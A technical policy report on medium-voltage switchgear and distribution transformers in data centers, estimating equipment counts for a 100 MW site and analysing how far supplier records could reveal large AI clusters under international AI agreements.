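# Medium-voltage switchgear and distribution transformers in data centers: fragmented supply and the limits of monitoring through suppliers

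## How power reaches the racks, and the equipment at each voltage

Medium-voltage switchgear and distribution transformers carry power across a large site, from the transmission grid connection to the circuits inside its buildings. Hospitals, factories and airports have some of this equipment, and data centers need a great deal of it. The largest data centers hold AI clusters, which are large sets of AI chips that run together.

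Electric power is the usual measure of a computing cluster's size, because owners rarely publish how much computing they have installed. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, rate the megawatt (MW) among the most useful proxies, though it is rough because newer chips do more with the same power. They give 100 MW as the size of a large data center, and estimated that 110 to 225 sites worldwide exceeded it at the time. Someone trying to find large clusters, for example to check that a rival state was keeping an agreement on AI, could try asking the firms that sold the electrical equipment. How well that could work depends partly on how many pieces of equipment a site needs at each voltage, how big they are, and whether a factory has to design them for that site.

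### From the transmission line to the rack

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of voltage times current. A site's load in MVA is slightly higher than its load in megawatts because, in an alternating-current circuit, the current and voltage do not peak at exactly the same moment. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts to MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, a common planning value, a 100 MW site needs about 105 MVA (100 ÷ 0.95).

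The grid delivers three-phase power, for which capacity is S = √3 × V × I, where V is voltage and I is current. At 105 MVA, the current is about 264 amperes at 230 kilovolts (kV), 1,760 amperes at 34.5 kV and 126,000 amperes at 480 volts. Conductors heat up with current, so carrying 126,000 amperes across a campus would be impractical. Large sites therefore take in power at high voltage (typically 69 kV and up), distribute it at medium voltage (roughly 1 to 38 kV), and step it down to a few hundred volts only close to the servers.

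Pittsburg Data Hub's *Application for Small Power Plant Exemption* (2024), a permit filing for a 92 MW data center in California, covers nearly the whole path from the grid to the racks. Power from the 230 kV line first passes through high-voltage circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a short circuit. The local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, was to build a switching station with six of them. The developer planned two more in its own substation next door, rated for a system voltage of up to 245 kV and a fault current of up to 40,000 amperes.

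Switchgear is the general name for breakers, switches and protective relays in an enclosure, and there are two common ways to insulate it. Air-insulated switchgear relies mostly on the distance between live parts, which makes it simple and bulky. Gas-insulated switchgear seals the live parts in a metal housing filled with a gas, usually sulfur hexafluoride, that resists sparking much better than air, so it takes up far less room. Sulfur hexafluoride is also a very strong greenhouse gas, and California is phasing out new equipment that contains it. Pittsburg Data Hub planned to order its two gas-insulated breakers in 2025 so they would arrive before the January 1, 2027 cut-off for their class.

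After the breakers, the main power transformers step high voltage down to medium voltage. The Pittsburg design has two 100 MVA transformers that step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV. Transformers of this size are almost always liquid-filled, meaning the steel core and copper windings sit in a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. Oil can leak, so the developer planned a containment pit around each transformer.

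Medium-voltage switchgear then divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any cable that develops a fault. It comes as a lineup, a row of steel cabinets (sections) that usually hold one breaker or switch each. Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 101* (2016) is a large equipment maker's ready-made plan for a site with a peak demand of 80 MVA. It has air-insulated lineups of 12 kV and 2,500 amperes at the head of the site and 1,250-ampere lineups in each building. At the Pittsburg site's 34.5 kV, the same power needs about a third of the current.

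Distribution transformers then lower medium voltage to the building's voltage, which is 480 volts in the California filing and 400 volts in Schneider's design. They can be liquid-filled, like the larger transformers, or dry-type, which are cooled by air and insulated with resin or varnish. A dry-type unit is usually bigger and less efficient for its rating, but it poses less of a fire risk and can be installed indoors near the load. Buyers can often choose either type. Schneider, for example, offers its dry-type Trihal line or its oil-filled Minera line for the same 2.5 MVA position. When a manufacturer joins the transformer to its medium- and low-voltage switchgear, the combination is called a unit substation.

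Low-voltage switchgear carries power from each distribution transformer to the servers and cooling. Its current limit also keeps those transformers small. The Pittsburg and Schneider designs both use 4,000-ampere boards, which by the formula above can carry 3.3 MVA at 480 volts or 2.8 MVA at 400. The transformers are about that size, at 3.36 MVA in Pittsburg and 2.5 MVA in Schneider's design. A much larger transformer would need a board that could carry more current and withstand a worse short circuit than this standard size can. Even with every board at its limit, 105 MVA at 480 volts would take 32 boards. The number of units at this step therefore follows from the physics of low voltage, regardless of the market.

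The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with power electronics, sits between the switchgear and the servers. It normally converts alternating current to direct current and back again, which smooths out disturbances and keeps the batteries charged. *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility SPPE Application* (2025), DayZen LLC's filing for a 97.3 MW data center in San José, states that when the utility supply fails, a diesel generator needs about ten seconds to start and the changeover takes about fifteen. The batteries can carry the servers for at least five minutes. Both California sites use 2 MW UPS systems and 3 MW generators, with one of each behind every distribution transformer.

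The power chain ends at the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Each rack supplies its servers through power distribution units, which are essentially industrial socket strips. The California designs assume an average of 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, a figure for ordinary servers. AI racks draw far more, so a site with the same total power needs fewer of them. The number of transformers upstream hardly changes, because it depends on the total load.

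Not every site has every step. Schneider's design replaces the central UPS for the servers with small 90-second batteries in the racks. ABB's *Next Generation Medium Voltage Architecture for AI Data Centers* argues for moving the UPS up to medium voltage, and ABB sells such a UPS. Siemens (2026) published a design for Nvidia's AI systems that starts from a 34.5 kV utility connection, so the owner has no high-voltage equipment. Siemens is also developing power electronics that would replace several steps with one conversion from medium voltage to direct current.

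### What redundancy does to the count

Data centers keep spare equipment so that a failure or repair does not stop the servers. Designers write N for just enough equipment to carry the load, N+1 for one extra unit, and 2N for two complete sets. Schneider Electric (2025) uses these labels for the standard layouts of a modular data center. Large sites often choose a layout in between, with the spare capacity spread across a group of units that all run continuously.

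The Pittsburg design has six data halls, each with six electrical lineups. A lineup is a full chain of transformer, switchboard, UPS and generator. Any five lineups can carry the hall's load, which the developer calls "6 to make 5", so a hall that needs 15 MW gets 18 MW of equipment. In general, if n − 1 units out of n must be able to carry the load, the owner buys n/(n − 1) times the minimum equipment, and no unit should run above (n − 1)/n of its rating in normal operation. For n = 6, that means 1.2 times the equipment and a ceiling of 83%. The developer set the ceiling at 80%, with an alarm at 72%. If one of six units running at 80% fails, the other five go to 96%. If they started much higher, their breakers could trip on overload and shut down the servers.

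Each server has two power cords, each connected to a different lineup. It draws evenly on both until one fails, then takes all its power from the other. The site has only a fifth more transformers than the minimum because each lineup serves as the second path for its neighbors. NorthTown has slightly more spare equipment, with five lineups where four would do. Full duplication is the case n = 2, with twice the equipment and a ceiling of 50%.

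The main transformers follow the same formula but need far fewer spare units. At Pittsburg, one extra main transformer covers the whole site. Lower down, each hall needs its own spare chain, which adds six chains at Pittsburg and eight at NorthTown. Even so, the grid connection has proportionally more redundancy than the halls (double, against 1.2 times).

### The equipment count for 100 MW

A site whose total demand, servers and cooling together, peaks at 100 MW, or 105 MVA, could be supplied by three 60 MVA main transformers. With one out of service, the other two could supply 120 MVA and would run at 88% of their rating. If the distribution transformers are rated at 3 MVA and loaded to 80%, each supplies 2.4 MVA, so the site needs 44 of them (105 ÷ 2.4, rounded up). If the owner duplicates every path with a second set, it needs 88.

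Published designs of about this size are easy to find in California because developers there have to describe their equipment in public to get an exemption from state licensing. The state's Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants above 50 MW, including the backup generators of data centers, and can exempt those below 100 MW. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026), this exemption is part of why every existing data center in the state stays under 100 MW. The table compares the two filings with Schneider's plan. The main transformers for NorthTown are those listed in *Northtown Backup Generating Facility*, an entry in CEQAnet, the state's register of environmental reviews. The megawatt figure for Schneider's plan assumes a power factor of 0.95, and the last column is simple scaling.

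| Design | Peak demand | Main transformers | Distribution transformers | Arrangement in the halls | Distribution transformers per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburg Data Hub | 92 MW | 2 of 100 MVA | 36 of 3.36 MVA | 6 to make 5 | 39 |
| DayZen LLC (NorthTown) | 97.3 MW | 2 of 105 MVA | 40 | 5 to make 4 | 41 |
| Schneider Electric | 80 MVA (about 76 MW) | 3 of 40 MVA | 36 of 2.5 MVA | no spare transformers | 47 |

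The estimate of 44 holds up well. Pittsburg has 121 MVA of distribution transformers for 92 MW of demand; scaled to 100 MW and divided into units of 3 MVA, that is 44 almost exactly. Schneider's plan, treated the same way, gives 40. (The odd rating of 3.36 MVA is probably a standard 3 MVA liquid-filled transformer with permission to run 10 degrees hotter, which customarily adds 12%.)

A 100 MW site probably needs about 40 to 50 distribution transformers rather than 88, though an unusually cautious owner might install 70 to 90. None of the three designs duplicates its distribution transformers, and the estimate of 44 assumes 80% loading, which already includes the spare capacity of a shared scheme. With no spare capacity and every unit at full load, 36 would be enough. Full duplication would take 72 if each set could run at its full rating in an emergency, or 88 if the owner wanted to keep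 the 80% margin even then.

Scaling up Schneider's plan gives three 60 MVA transformers at the grid connection. The California developers preferred two transformers, either of which can carry the site alone. For a full 100 MW, each would need to be about 110 MVA. The connection also needs a handful of high-voltage breakers, eight at Pittsburg including the utility's six.

Medium-voltage switchgear is as numerous as the distribution transformers. Schneider's plan for a site of about 76 MW has 45 switchgear assemblies: three main lineups, six lineups in the buildings, and a small transfer switchboard at each of the 36 distribution transformers. Each transfer switchboard has two incoming connections and one outgoing, so the transfer switchboards alone have 108 connections.

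These equipment counts depend on whether "100 MW" means the load of the whole facility or of the servers alone, as vendors and AI companies often intend. Siemens allows 136 MW of facility capacity for 100 MW of server load. At that size, the distribution step would need about 60 transformers of 3 MVA, and if one of three 60 MVA main transformers were out of service, the other two could not carry the full load. In the three published designs, each distribution transformer corresponds to a design maximum of between 1.6 and 1.8 MW of server load. Pittsburg Data Hub sized its equipment for the hottest hour in twenty years. Even with every server at full load, it expected demand to average 71 MW, against a peak of 92 MW. In its experience, its tenants use only 85 to 90% of the capacity they lease.

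Newer AI sites are often much larger than anything in the California filings, but they repeat the same lower-voltage steps. Siemens builds up its 100 MW of servers from eight identical blocks and intends the same blocks for sites of several hundred megawatts. By the arithmetic above, a gigawatt site would need about 440 distribution transformers.

### Built to order, or out of a catalogue

A main power transformer must be designed for its site. Its high-voltage side must match the local grid, which in Schneider's plan could be anything from 90 to 140 kV depending on the country. Schneider specifies an impedance, the property that limits how much current flows in a short circuit, of 13%, so that a fault on the site stays below the 25,000 amperes that its medium-voltage switchgear can withstand. Customizing the main transformer allows the equipment downstream to be standard. A 100 MVA transformer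 weighs on the order of a hundred tonnes and travels by special transport. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022) traces delays to bushings (the insulated terminals where conductors enter the tank), tap changers (switches that adjust the output voltage) and a shortage of factory space for testing. *Solving the Gridlock*, from the American energy research group RMI, puts the wait for a large power transformer at up to four years. "Large" usually starts at about 100 MVA, so an owner who chose three 60 MVA units might wait less.

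The utility, rather than the data center, sometimes buys the equipment. Under Schneider's plan, the utility builds the high-voltage substation up to the meter, and the data center owner buys the transformers behind the meter. For another California project, the California Energy Commission describes a new 60 kV substation that the local utility, Silicon Valley Power, would eventually own and operate as part of its network.

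Distribution transformers and medium-voltage switchgear are closer to standard products. Schneider's plan names product lines and repeats one transformer size 36 times, and the assemblies leave the factory already tested. Siemens also supplies its medium- and low-voltage equipment on prefabricated skids. But utilities insist on their own sizes and voltages, so the United States has more than 80,000 types of transformer by RMI's count, and RMI blames this variety for holding back production. A data center developer who needs forty identical units is easier to supply than a utility, and can often redesign around whatever rating is available. A 3 MVA transformer that feeds a row of AI servers could also feed a hospital or a car plant, whereas the two or three large transformers at the substation were designed for that site's grid voltage and load and would be hard to use elsewhere without checking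 that they fit.

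## When suppliers can reveal a large cluster

Supplier-based monitoring means learning of clusters from the order, delivery or service records of the firms that equip them. The monitor could be an intelligence agency, an international inspectorate, or a government that requires manufacturers on its territory to report large orders.

Better-known ways to find a cluster use evidence other than supplier records, such as satellite images of a data center's cooling equipment, which is large for the size of the building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement measures for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellite detection is reliable only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The figure comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below. A 100 MW site is far above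 this limit, so supplier records would add most where the owner has disguised the site or has not built it yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 of these chips in one place but do not rule it out.

Inspectors can use metering to look for a large, flat load in electric utilities' records. Servers run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines have the same flat profile, and the US government has counted 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A meter also registers nothing until the site is running, and the utility's meters miss any power the site generates for itself.

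Chip tracking follows AI chips from the factory to a known data center, so it comes closest to monitoring what an AI agreement would restrict. An order for transformers only indicates how much power someone plans to use at a site, and doesn't directly show what the power is for. But the owner has to place the order well before the site can run, and the equipment is so heavy that it rarely moves once installed.

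### What a manufacturer knows about an order

To build a transformer, a manufacturer has to know its rating, input and output voltages, and impedance, as well as how many units the customer wants and by when. It learns much more about an order for a main power transformer, because it has to design the unit for a particular site and someone has to plan special transport. A distribution transformer travels on an ordinary truck, so beyond the basic order details the manufacturer needs only a delivery address.

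Suppliers can learn more after the sale. Commissioning is the testing and adjustment of equipment on site before it first carries power. Whoever commissions medium-voltage switchgear must set its protective relays to suit the site's load and the supply's fault current, so they usually see a diagram of the whole electrical system. The warranty links a serial number to a customer and often to a location. Later, the owner may order spare parts or a service visit.

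The manufacturer often does not deal with the owner directly, which limits what it can reveal. An electrical contractor may buy the equipment as part of a larger building contract, and the manufacturer then probably knows the delivery address but may have only a project name for the customer. A distributor may buy for stock and resell. An integrator, which assembles components from several makers into a finished switchboard or power module, takes delivery at its own factory. In these last two cases, the manufacturer knows the rating and quantity but may never learn where the equipment ended up unless it breaks under warranty. Independent testing companies may also do the commissioning, in which case they hold the most revealing documents.

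A monitor could also ask distributors, contractors and testing companies for their records, but this would be a larger task because there are many more of them than there are manufacturers. The size of each order also matters. An order for 44 identical 3 MVA transformers, all for one address, suggests a data center or some other very large user of power, while an order for four could be for a hospital. If the owner buys through several channels, the monitor would have to combine the orders to see that the total is unusual, and the delivery address is about the only detail the records would share.

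Chip sales records, unlike deliveries of electrical equipment, are better evidence of who has computing power than of where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Equipment deliveries are better evidence of where computing power could be, so the two together would be more useful than either alone.

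### Proposals to use purchase records

The idea of monitoring through suppliers comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies watch international trade for purchases that suggest a secret weapons program, using informants, intercepted shipments and information from allies. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program went further by requiring Iran to notify an oversight body of a wide range of nuclear-related purchases.

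Purchases of ordinary goods can also be revealing. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed, and the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been trying to build a secret reactor. Baker uses the case to show that a state hiding something can accidentally contradict itself. The case also shows the limits of such records, since they only helped inspectors assess a site that had already drawn attention.

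The IAEA now does this kind of comparison routinely. It says its trade analysts look for inconsistencies in the quantities, dates and locations of transfers and in the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. Going directly to suppliers has been harder to agree on. The IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009) describes a plan to tell the agency about procurement enquiries and refused export licenses and to give it information from commercial suppliers, but a committee failed to adopt any specific recommendations on the plan.

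For AI, Baker suggests monitoring purchases of equipment used to build and operate data centers as one of several ways to find undeclared sites. Others include satellite images and challenge inspections, in which inspectors may visit almost any location to settle a suspicion. Baker does not name the equipment and presents the whole scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not a recommendation. For firms that supply chip factories, the scheme includes cameras and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves their gates, but Baker would consider these measures only for "highly centralized suppliers".

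Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give suppliers a minor role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They set out six main layers of verification, which range from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. Information from data-center suppliers is one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, all of which they consider either highly limited in scope or clearly circumventable. The two-sentence entry suggests looking at suppliers' public statements and private documents because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips.

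Baker and colleagues also describe how a weak mechanism can support a stronger one. A state might put a data center under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies have ever built one. The state would probably have to hire one of them, and an employee could then report the project. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a more ordinary form of concealment would avoid this problem, though it would cost more and involve more people than an open site. The example works only because so few firms can do the job, so it would not apply to a purchase that dozens of firms could fill.

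Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose treating it as evidence of a violation if customs data show a region suddenly importing far more AI chips "or other critical components" than its declared facilities need. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US program that checks before and after shipment whether exported defense equipment is going to the customer named on the license. They do not mention electrical equipment, and customs categories for transformers also include imports for every other kind of user. Their example of how a country could defeat the method is making its own chips, and far more countries can make their own transformers.

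Most of this literature favors tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three reasons. First, they expect that a state could hide sites of about 5,000 chips and that such sites could train a model together. Second, they note that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI at the time, so a search for data centers would mostly find the wrong ones. Third, the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch. The second reason applies even more strongly to electrical equipment, because most transformers do not go to data centers. Still, they think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction.

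Chip tracking, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, also depends on there being few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could stop production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also list sales records as one way to find hidden facilities, but don't specify which sales.

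*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have domestic authorities collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers and compare them with the clusters that owners had declared. Foreign inspectors could check samples. The paper argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Whether transformer purchases can be traced in the same way depends on how many sales channels there are.

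### The argument for the grid connection

None of these works asks which pieces of electrical equipment a monitor should follow. What they have to say about narrow supply chains and specialized firms does suggest an answer, though, and it can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. Suppliers reveal a cluster only if the firms that report leave the buyer no adequate alternative.
2. Medium-voltage equipment offers such alternatives.
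3. High-voltage transformers do not.
4. Every cluster of concern buys high-voltage transformers.

The conclusion that suppliers can reveal large clusters only at the grid connection combines two independent claims. Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that monitoring won't work through suppliers of switchgear and distribution transformers, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim that it will work at the grid connection. If buyers also had plenty of alternatives for large transformers, the first claim would still hold but the second would fail, and suppliers could not reveal large clusters at either voltage.

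An alternative source is adequate if its equipment meets the specification, arrives in time and costs no more than the buyer will pay. A government with a secret project might accept a large markup, which would hardly affect the budget because transformers and switchgear cost little compared with the chips they serve.

The argument has some gaps. Premise 1 gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because even if a buyer had no alternative to a certain group of makers, the monitor would learn nothing if those makers did not report or did not know where their equipment went. The "only" is also too strong unless something like premise 2 holds for everything else a data center buys, such as generators, chillers and batteries, and for the parts inside the switchgear. Those parts could come from far fewer firms than the finished product does.

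Premise 4 depends on what counts as a cluster of concern, and the argument can only apply to large single sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and spreads them over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and a demand of about 6 MW. They think a government could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. A 6 MW site needs about three distribution transformers at the loading assumed earlier, and the local utility can normally supply it at medium voltage. The 20 sites would therefore buy some 60 distribution transformers and perhaps no high-voltage transformers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At about 1 kW per chip, 16 H100s would draw 16 kW, which many ordinary buildings could supply without new equipment.

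### Measuring concentration

Economists have two standard measures of how far a few firms dominate a market. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few, usually four, and goes by the abbreviation CR4. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms have an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Unlike the concentration ratio, the HHI gives extra weight to large firms because it squares their shares. Four firms with 20% each have the same CR4 (80%) as one firm with 65% and three with 5% each, but they add 1,600 to the HHI instead of 4,300.

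American competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine closely. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. They generally regard markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated.

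The HHI divided by 10,000 is the probability that two orders go to the same maker, if each goes to a maker at random in proportion to market share. In a hypothetical market where one firm has 35% and thirteen others have 5% each, the CR4 is 50% and the HHI is 1,225 + 325 = 1,550, so two random orders would go to the same firm about one time in six. If a buyer spreads its orders in such a market, most of the makers it uses will have records of only a small fraction of them.

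But neither measure shows whether suppliers can reveal a cluster, because neither accounts for which suppliers report. A market split equally among four firms has an HHI of 2,500, well into the highly concentrated range. If three of them report and the fourth has spare capacity, a buyer who wants to stay out of the records can order from the fourth. If a law required all the firms in the fourteen-firm market to report, that buyer would have no unreported supplier to use. Concentration does affect how hard it is to get every maker to report, and premise 2 relies on the assumption that this is too hard for medium-voltage equipment.

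That assumption is plausible for an international monitor, which would need firms in several rival countries to cooperate. It is less obvious for a government that only wants to know about clusters on its own territory and can regulate both imports and domestic factories.

### What partial coverage can reveal

Coverage is the share of usable supply that comes from firms whose records the monitor can see. If a buyer places n orders, and each goes independently to a maker chosen at random in proportion to supply, the chance that the monitor sees at least one is

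P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

where c is the coverage. At 35% coverage, the monitor misses any one order with probability 0.65 and misses all of ten with probability 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. It sees at least one of them about 99% of the time. If the buyer places a single bulk order instead, the chance is 35%. And if the buyer deliberately chooses a maker that does not report, it is zero.

| Coverage | Ten independent orders | Three independent orders | One bulk order | Buyer chooses a maker that does not report |
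|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 49% | 20% | 0% |
| 35% | 99% | 73% | 35% | 0% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 94% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 0% |

The last column stays at zero as long as the makers that do not report can fill the order.

According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities. For the same chance of detection, the monitor would need 21% coverage if the buyer placed ten independent orders, 68% if it placed two, and 90% if it placed one.

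Nuclear inspectors also rely on random sampling, but they choose the sample themselves. A plant operator does not know which containers they will open and so cannot take material only from those that will stay closed. In supplier-based monitoring, the buyer chooses the makers, so the formula is valid only if that choice does not depend on which makers report.

When supply is spread over so many capable makers that a buyer can easily replace any few of them, a buyer who selects suppliers with reporting in mind can evade monitoring. If anything, this fragmentation makes it easier to detect a buyer who doesn't care which suppliers report, since buying many items from many firms creates more chances to appear in somebody's records. A company that builds a cluster openly, or before any agreement exists, has no reason to care, so old records are particularly useful. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues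 ask for records of chip sales from the years before their treaty. Records of transformer sales from the same years would cover almost entirely buyers who had no reason to hide.

But ten independent orders is a generous assumption. Data center owners prefer identical equipment because it simplifies maintenance and spare parts. The Pittsburg developer, for example, could easily buy all 36 distribution transformers from one maker. If the switchgear came from a second maker, there would be only two independent orders, and the chance of seeing at least one of them would be 58% at 35% coverage. A single firm might also supply both. The number of orders could be higher at larger sites, since an owner who needs several hundred transformers quickly may have to divide the order among several factories.

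A monitor who sees an order may also not recognize that it is part of a cluster. If a site's 44 distribution transformers are split across ten orders, each is for four or five units, enough for about 10 MVA. The monitor would have little reason to single out one of these from the many similar orders for factories and hospitals. At 35% coverage, the monitor has a 74% chance of seeing at least three of the ten orders, but only a 25% chance of seeing at least half. The monitor would probably miss a single bulk order, but could recognize the cluster from the order's size if it did appear.

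Monitoring enquiries as well as orders would improve the odds of detection. A buyer placing one large order usually asks several makers for a price first. If five makers quote and coverage is 35%, the chance that at least one of them reports to the monitor is about 88%, compared with 35% from the order alone. This is presumably why the plan described in the IAEA Bulletin included procurement enquiries. A selective buyer would again escape detection by asking only makers that do not report.

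An average coverage figure can also mislead when the reporting firms' market share differs between countries. Suppose that half of all demand comes from one group of countries, where the reporting firms have 70% of the market, and half from a rival group, where they sell nothing. Coverage is 35% overall but zero for any cluster in the rival group, even if the buyer makes no effort to avoid reporting firms and places a hundred orders. Detection therefore depends on coverage among the makers that a particular buyer would use, and in a verification problem the buyer of most interest is likely to be one that buys from domestic firms.

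The monitor might try to keep secret which makers report to it. Baker and colleagues discuss verification in general, with some methods open to outside review and others confidential. If a buyer could not tell which makers reported, it could not reliably avoid them, and the monitor would again have at least a 35% chance of seeing a bulk order. That may deter some buyers. But the makers' own staff would know about the arrangement, and a government buyer might have considerable influence over the manufacturers on its territory.

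### Spare capacity outside the monitor's view

A selective buyer needs to know how many units the makers that do not report could deliver next year, but market shares only measure what makers sold last year. If the buyer needs N units and the non-reporting makers could supply F units in time, at least N − F units have to come from makers that report. If F is at least N, none have to.

Even when reporting firms have a very high market share, F can be large enough to supply a large cluster. If the world's factories make 10,000 suitable distribution transformers a year and reporting firms account for 95% of them, the other firms make 500. If a tenth of those other firms' capacity is free, they can take an order for another 50, which is more than the 44 that a 100 MW site needs. A buyer who ordered only from them would not appear in any supplier's reports. But coverage of 60% might be enough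 if every other maker had sold out for the next two years.

Capacity also does not have to be idle for a buyer to use it. By paying more, a buyer can take another customer's place in the production schedule, and that customer then has to wait or go to a different maker. In the example, a buyer who needed 440 transformers for a gigawatt site could in principle get them all from the firms that do not report, but would have to displace most of those firms' regular customers. Those customers and their competitors would notice. If the buyer could use only the 50 free places, at least 390 of the 440 units would have to come from firms that report. A shortage therefore helps the monitor, especially when the site is large. Refurbished equipment and existing stocks make monitoring harder, because they add to F without appearing in any factory's output.

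Premise 1 is therefore a matter of degree. At medium voltage, whether the buyer has an adequate alternative depends on the number of makers, but also on the size of the site, how full the makers' order books are, and how long the buyer is willing to wait.

The same reasoning creates a difficulty for premise 3. A 100 MW site needs only two or three main transformers, so a single maker that does not report could supply the whole site if it had three free places in its schedule. A buyer indifferent to reporting would probably order all the transformers from one firm, so the chance of seeing the order would be no higher than the coverage. Large transformers would therefore reveal a cluster reliably only if nearly every capable maker reported or was fully booked.

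## Who makes medium-voltage switchgear

The five largest switchgear makers are Schneider Electric of France, Eaton (registered in Ireland but run from the United States), ABB of Switzerland, Siemens of Germany and GE Vernova of the United States. This ranking is from MarketsandMarkets' *Schneider Electric and ABB are Leading Players in the Switchgear Market*, a market-research summary that covers all voltages. GE Vernova is probably on the list because of its high-voltage equipment, since General Electric agreed in 2017 to sell its low- and medium-voltage division to ABB. The European Commission cleared the sale in *Case M.8678* (2018).

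The global groups build close to their customers. ABB manufactures in more than 40 countries and Schneider has 31 factories in India alone, though these also make other products. Japan and South Korea have several large makers, including Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba, LS Electric and HD Hyundai Electric. Chinese and Indian makers are strongest at home, where they compete on price and have long relationships with utilities and factories. Other makers are specialists, such as Powell Industries in Texas, which builds switchgear to order for oil and gas plants, utilities and, more recently, data centers.

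A long list of makers does not by itself establish premise 2, that medium-voltage equipment offers adequate alternatives. Recent American orders are useful evidence because the buyers could have bought from any of the largest groups, and some chose other makers.

### Data-center orders outside the top five

LS Electric has won a series of contracts for American AI data centers. The latest is a $93.8 million order for 38 kV and low-voltage switchgear, according to The Korea Times' *LS Electric wins $94 mil. order to supply power gear* (2026). Korean companies call 38 kV high voltage, though it is at the top of the medium-voltage range. The client, an unnamed technology company, has bought LS Electric's switchgear since the first phase of the project. This order and five earlier contracts, the first from September 2025, total about $556 million, some of it for transformers.

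These orders also suggest how quickly a buyer can take on a new supplier. Transformer Technology's *LS ELECTRIC Secures $92 Million Power Supply Contract* (2025) describes a client that gave LS Electric $21.5 million of work in late 2024 and early 2025. By November 2025, the same client had signed a contract four times as large for a site in Tennessee.

Delivery can also be quick. LS Electric announced a $70.4 million order for a 38 kV system in June 2026, for delivery between August and November, according to The Korea Times' *LS Electric wins $70 mil. North American data center contract* (2026). The client already knew the company, and LS Electric may have reserved factory capacity before the announcement, so a new customer would probably wait longer.

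Some orders reach the manufacturer through another company. *LS Electric lands $138.5m US power equipment deal* (Lim, 2026) reports that LS Electric has a contract with Bloom Energy, an American fuel-cell company, to supply equipment for a major technology company. *LS일렉트릭, 美 AI 데이터센터 전력설비 1853억원 수주* (Hong, 2026) adds that the equipment consists of 38 kV switchgear and distribution transformers for a data center in Pennsylvania that will generate its own power. Bloom has ordered more than $500 million of equipment from LS Electric since April 2025. Because LS Electric's customer is Bloom, which supplies the generators, a monitor who searched LS Electric's records for the names of AI companies might miss the order.

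Powell is much smaller than the global groups, but it has won even larger orders. MarketBeat reports that Powell won an order worth more than $75 million in early 2026 for medium-voltage equipment for a data center in the central United States. Soon afterwards, the company won a second data-center order, worth more than $400 million, according to Powell Industries (2026). Its revenue for the whole previous quarter was $297 million.

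However, Powell may have little room for a new customer. Its backlog at the end of March, before the $400 million order, was $1.8 billion, or about six quarters of work at its current pace.

Firms outside the top five can also equip a large data center. Two of them, Powell and LS Electric, are within reach of the US government or a close ally, and LS Electric does some manufacturing in Utah and Texas. A monitor with American and South Korean support could add both to its list, but it would have more difficulty with makers in a country that refused to cooperate.

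### Type tests and licensed panel builders

Medium-voltage switchgear is easier to start making than high-voltage switchgear, partly because it is modular. The steel cabinets, or cubicles, in a lineup mostly contain the same parts: copper busbars (which carry the current), a breaker, measuring transformers and a protective relay. A factory that can build one cubicle can build a longer lineup by repeating it. The factory needs metalworking machines and assembly space, but it can buy the breakers from another company.

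A newcomer can also learn from published standards what its product has to withstand. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers high- and medium-voltage switchgear in its 62271 series. Part 200 covers metal-enclosed switchgear above 1 kV and up to 52 kV. North America uses the C37 series from the IEEE, an engineering association. Engineers often call these the ANSI standards, after the American National Standards Institute.

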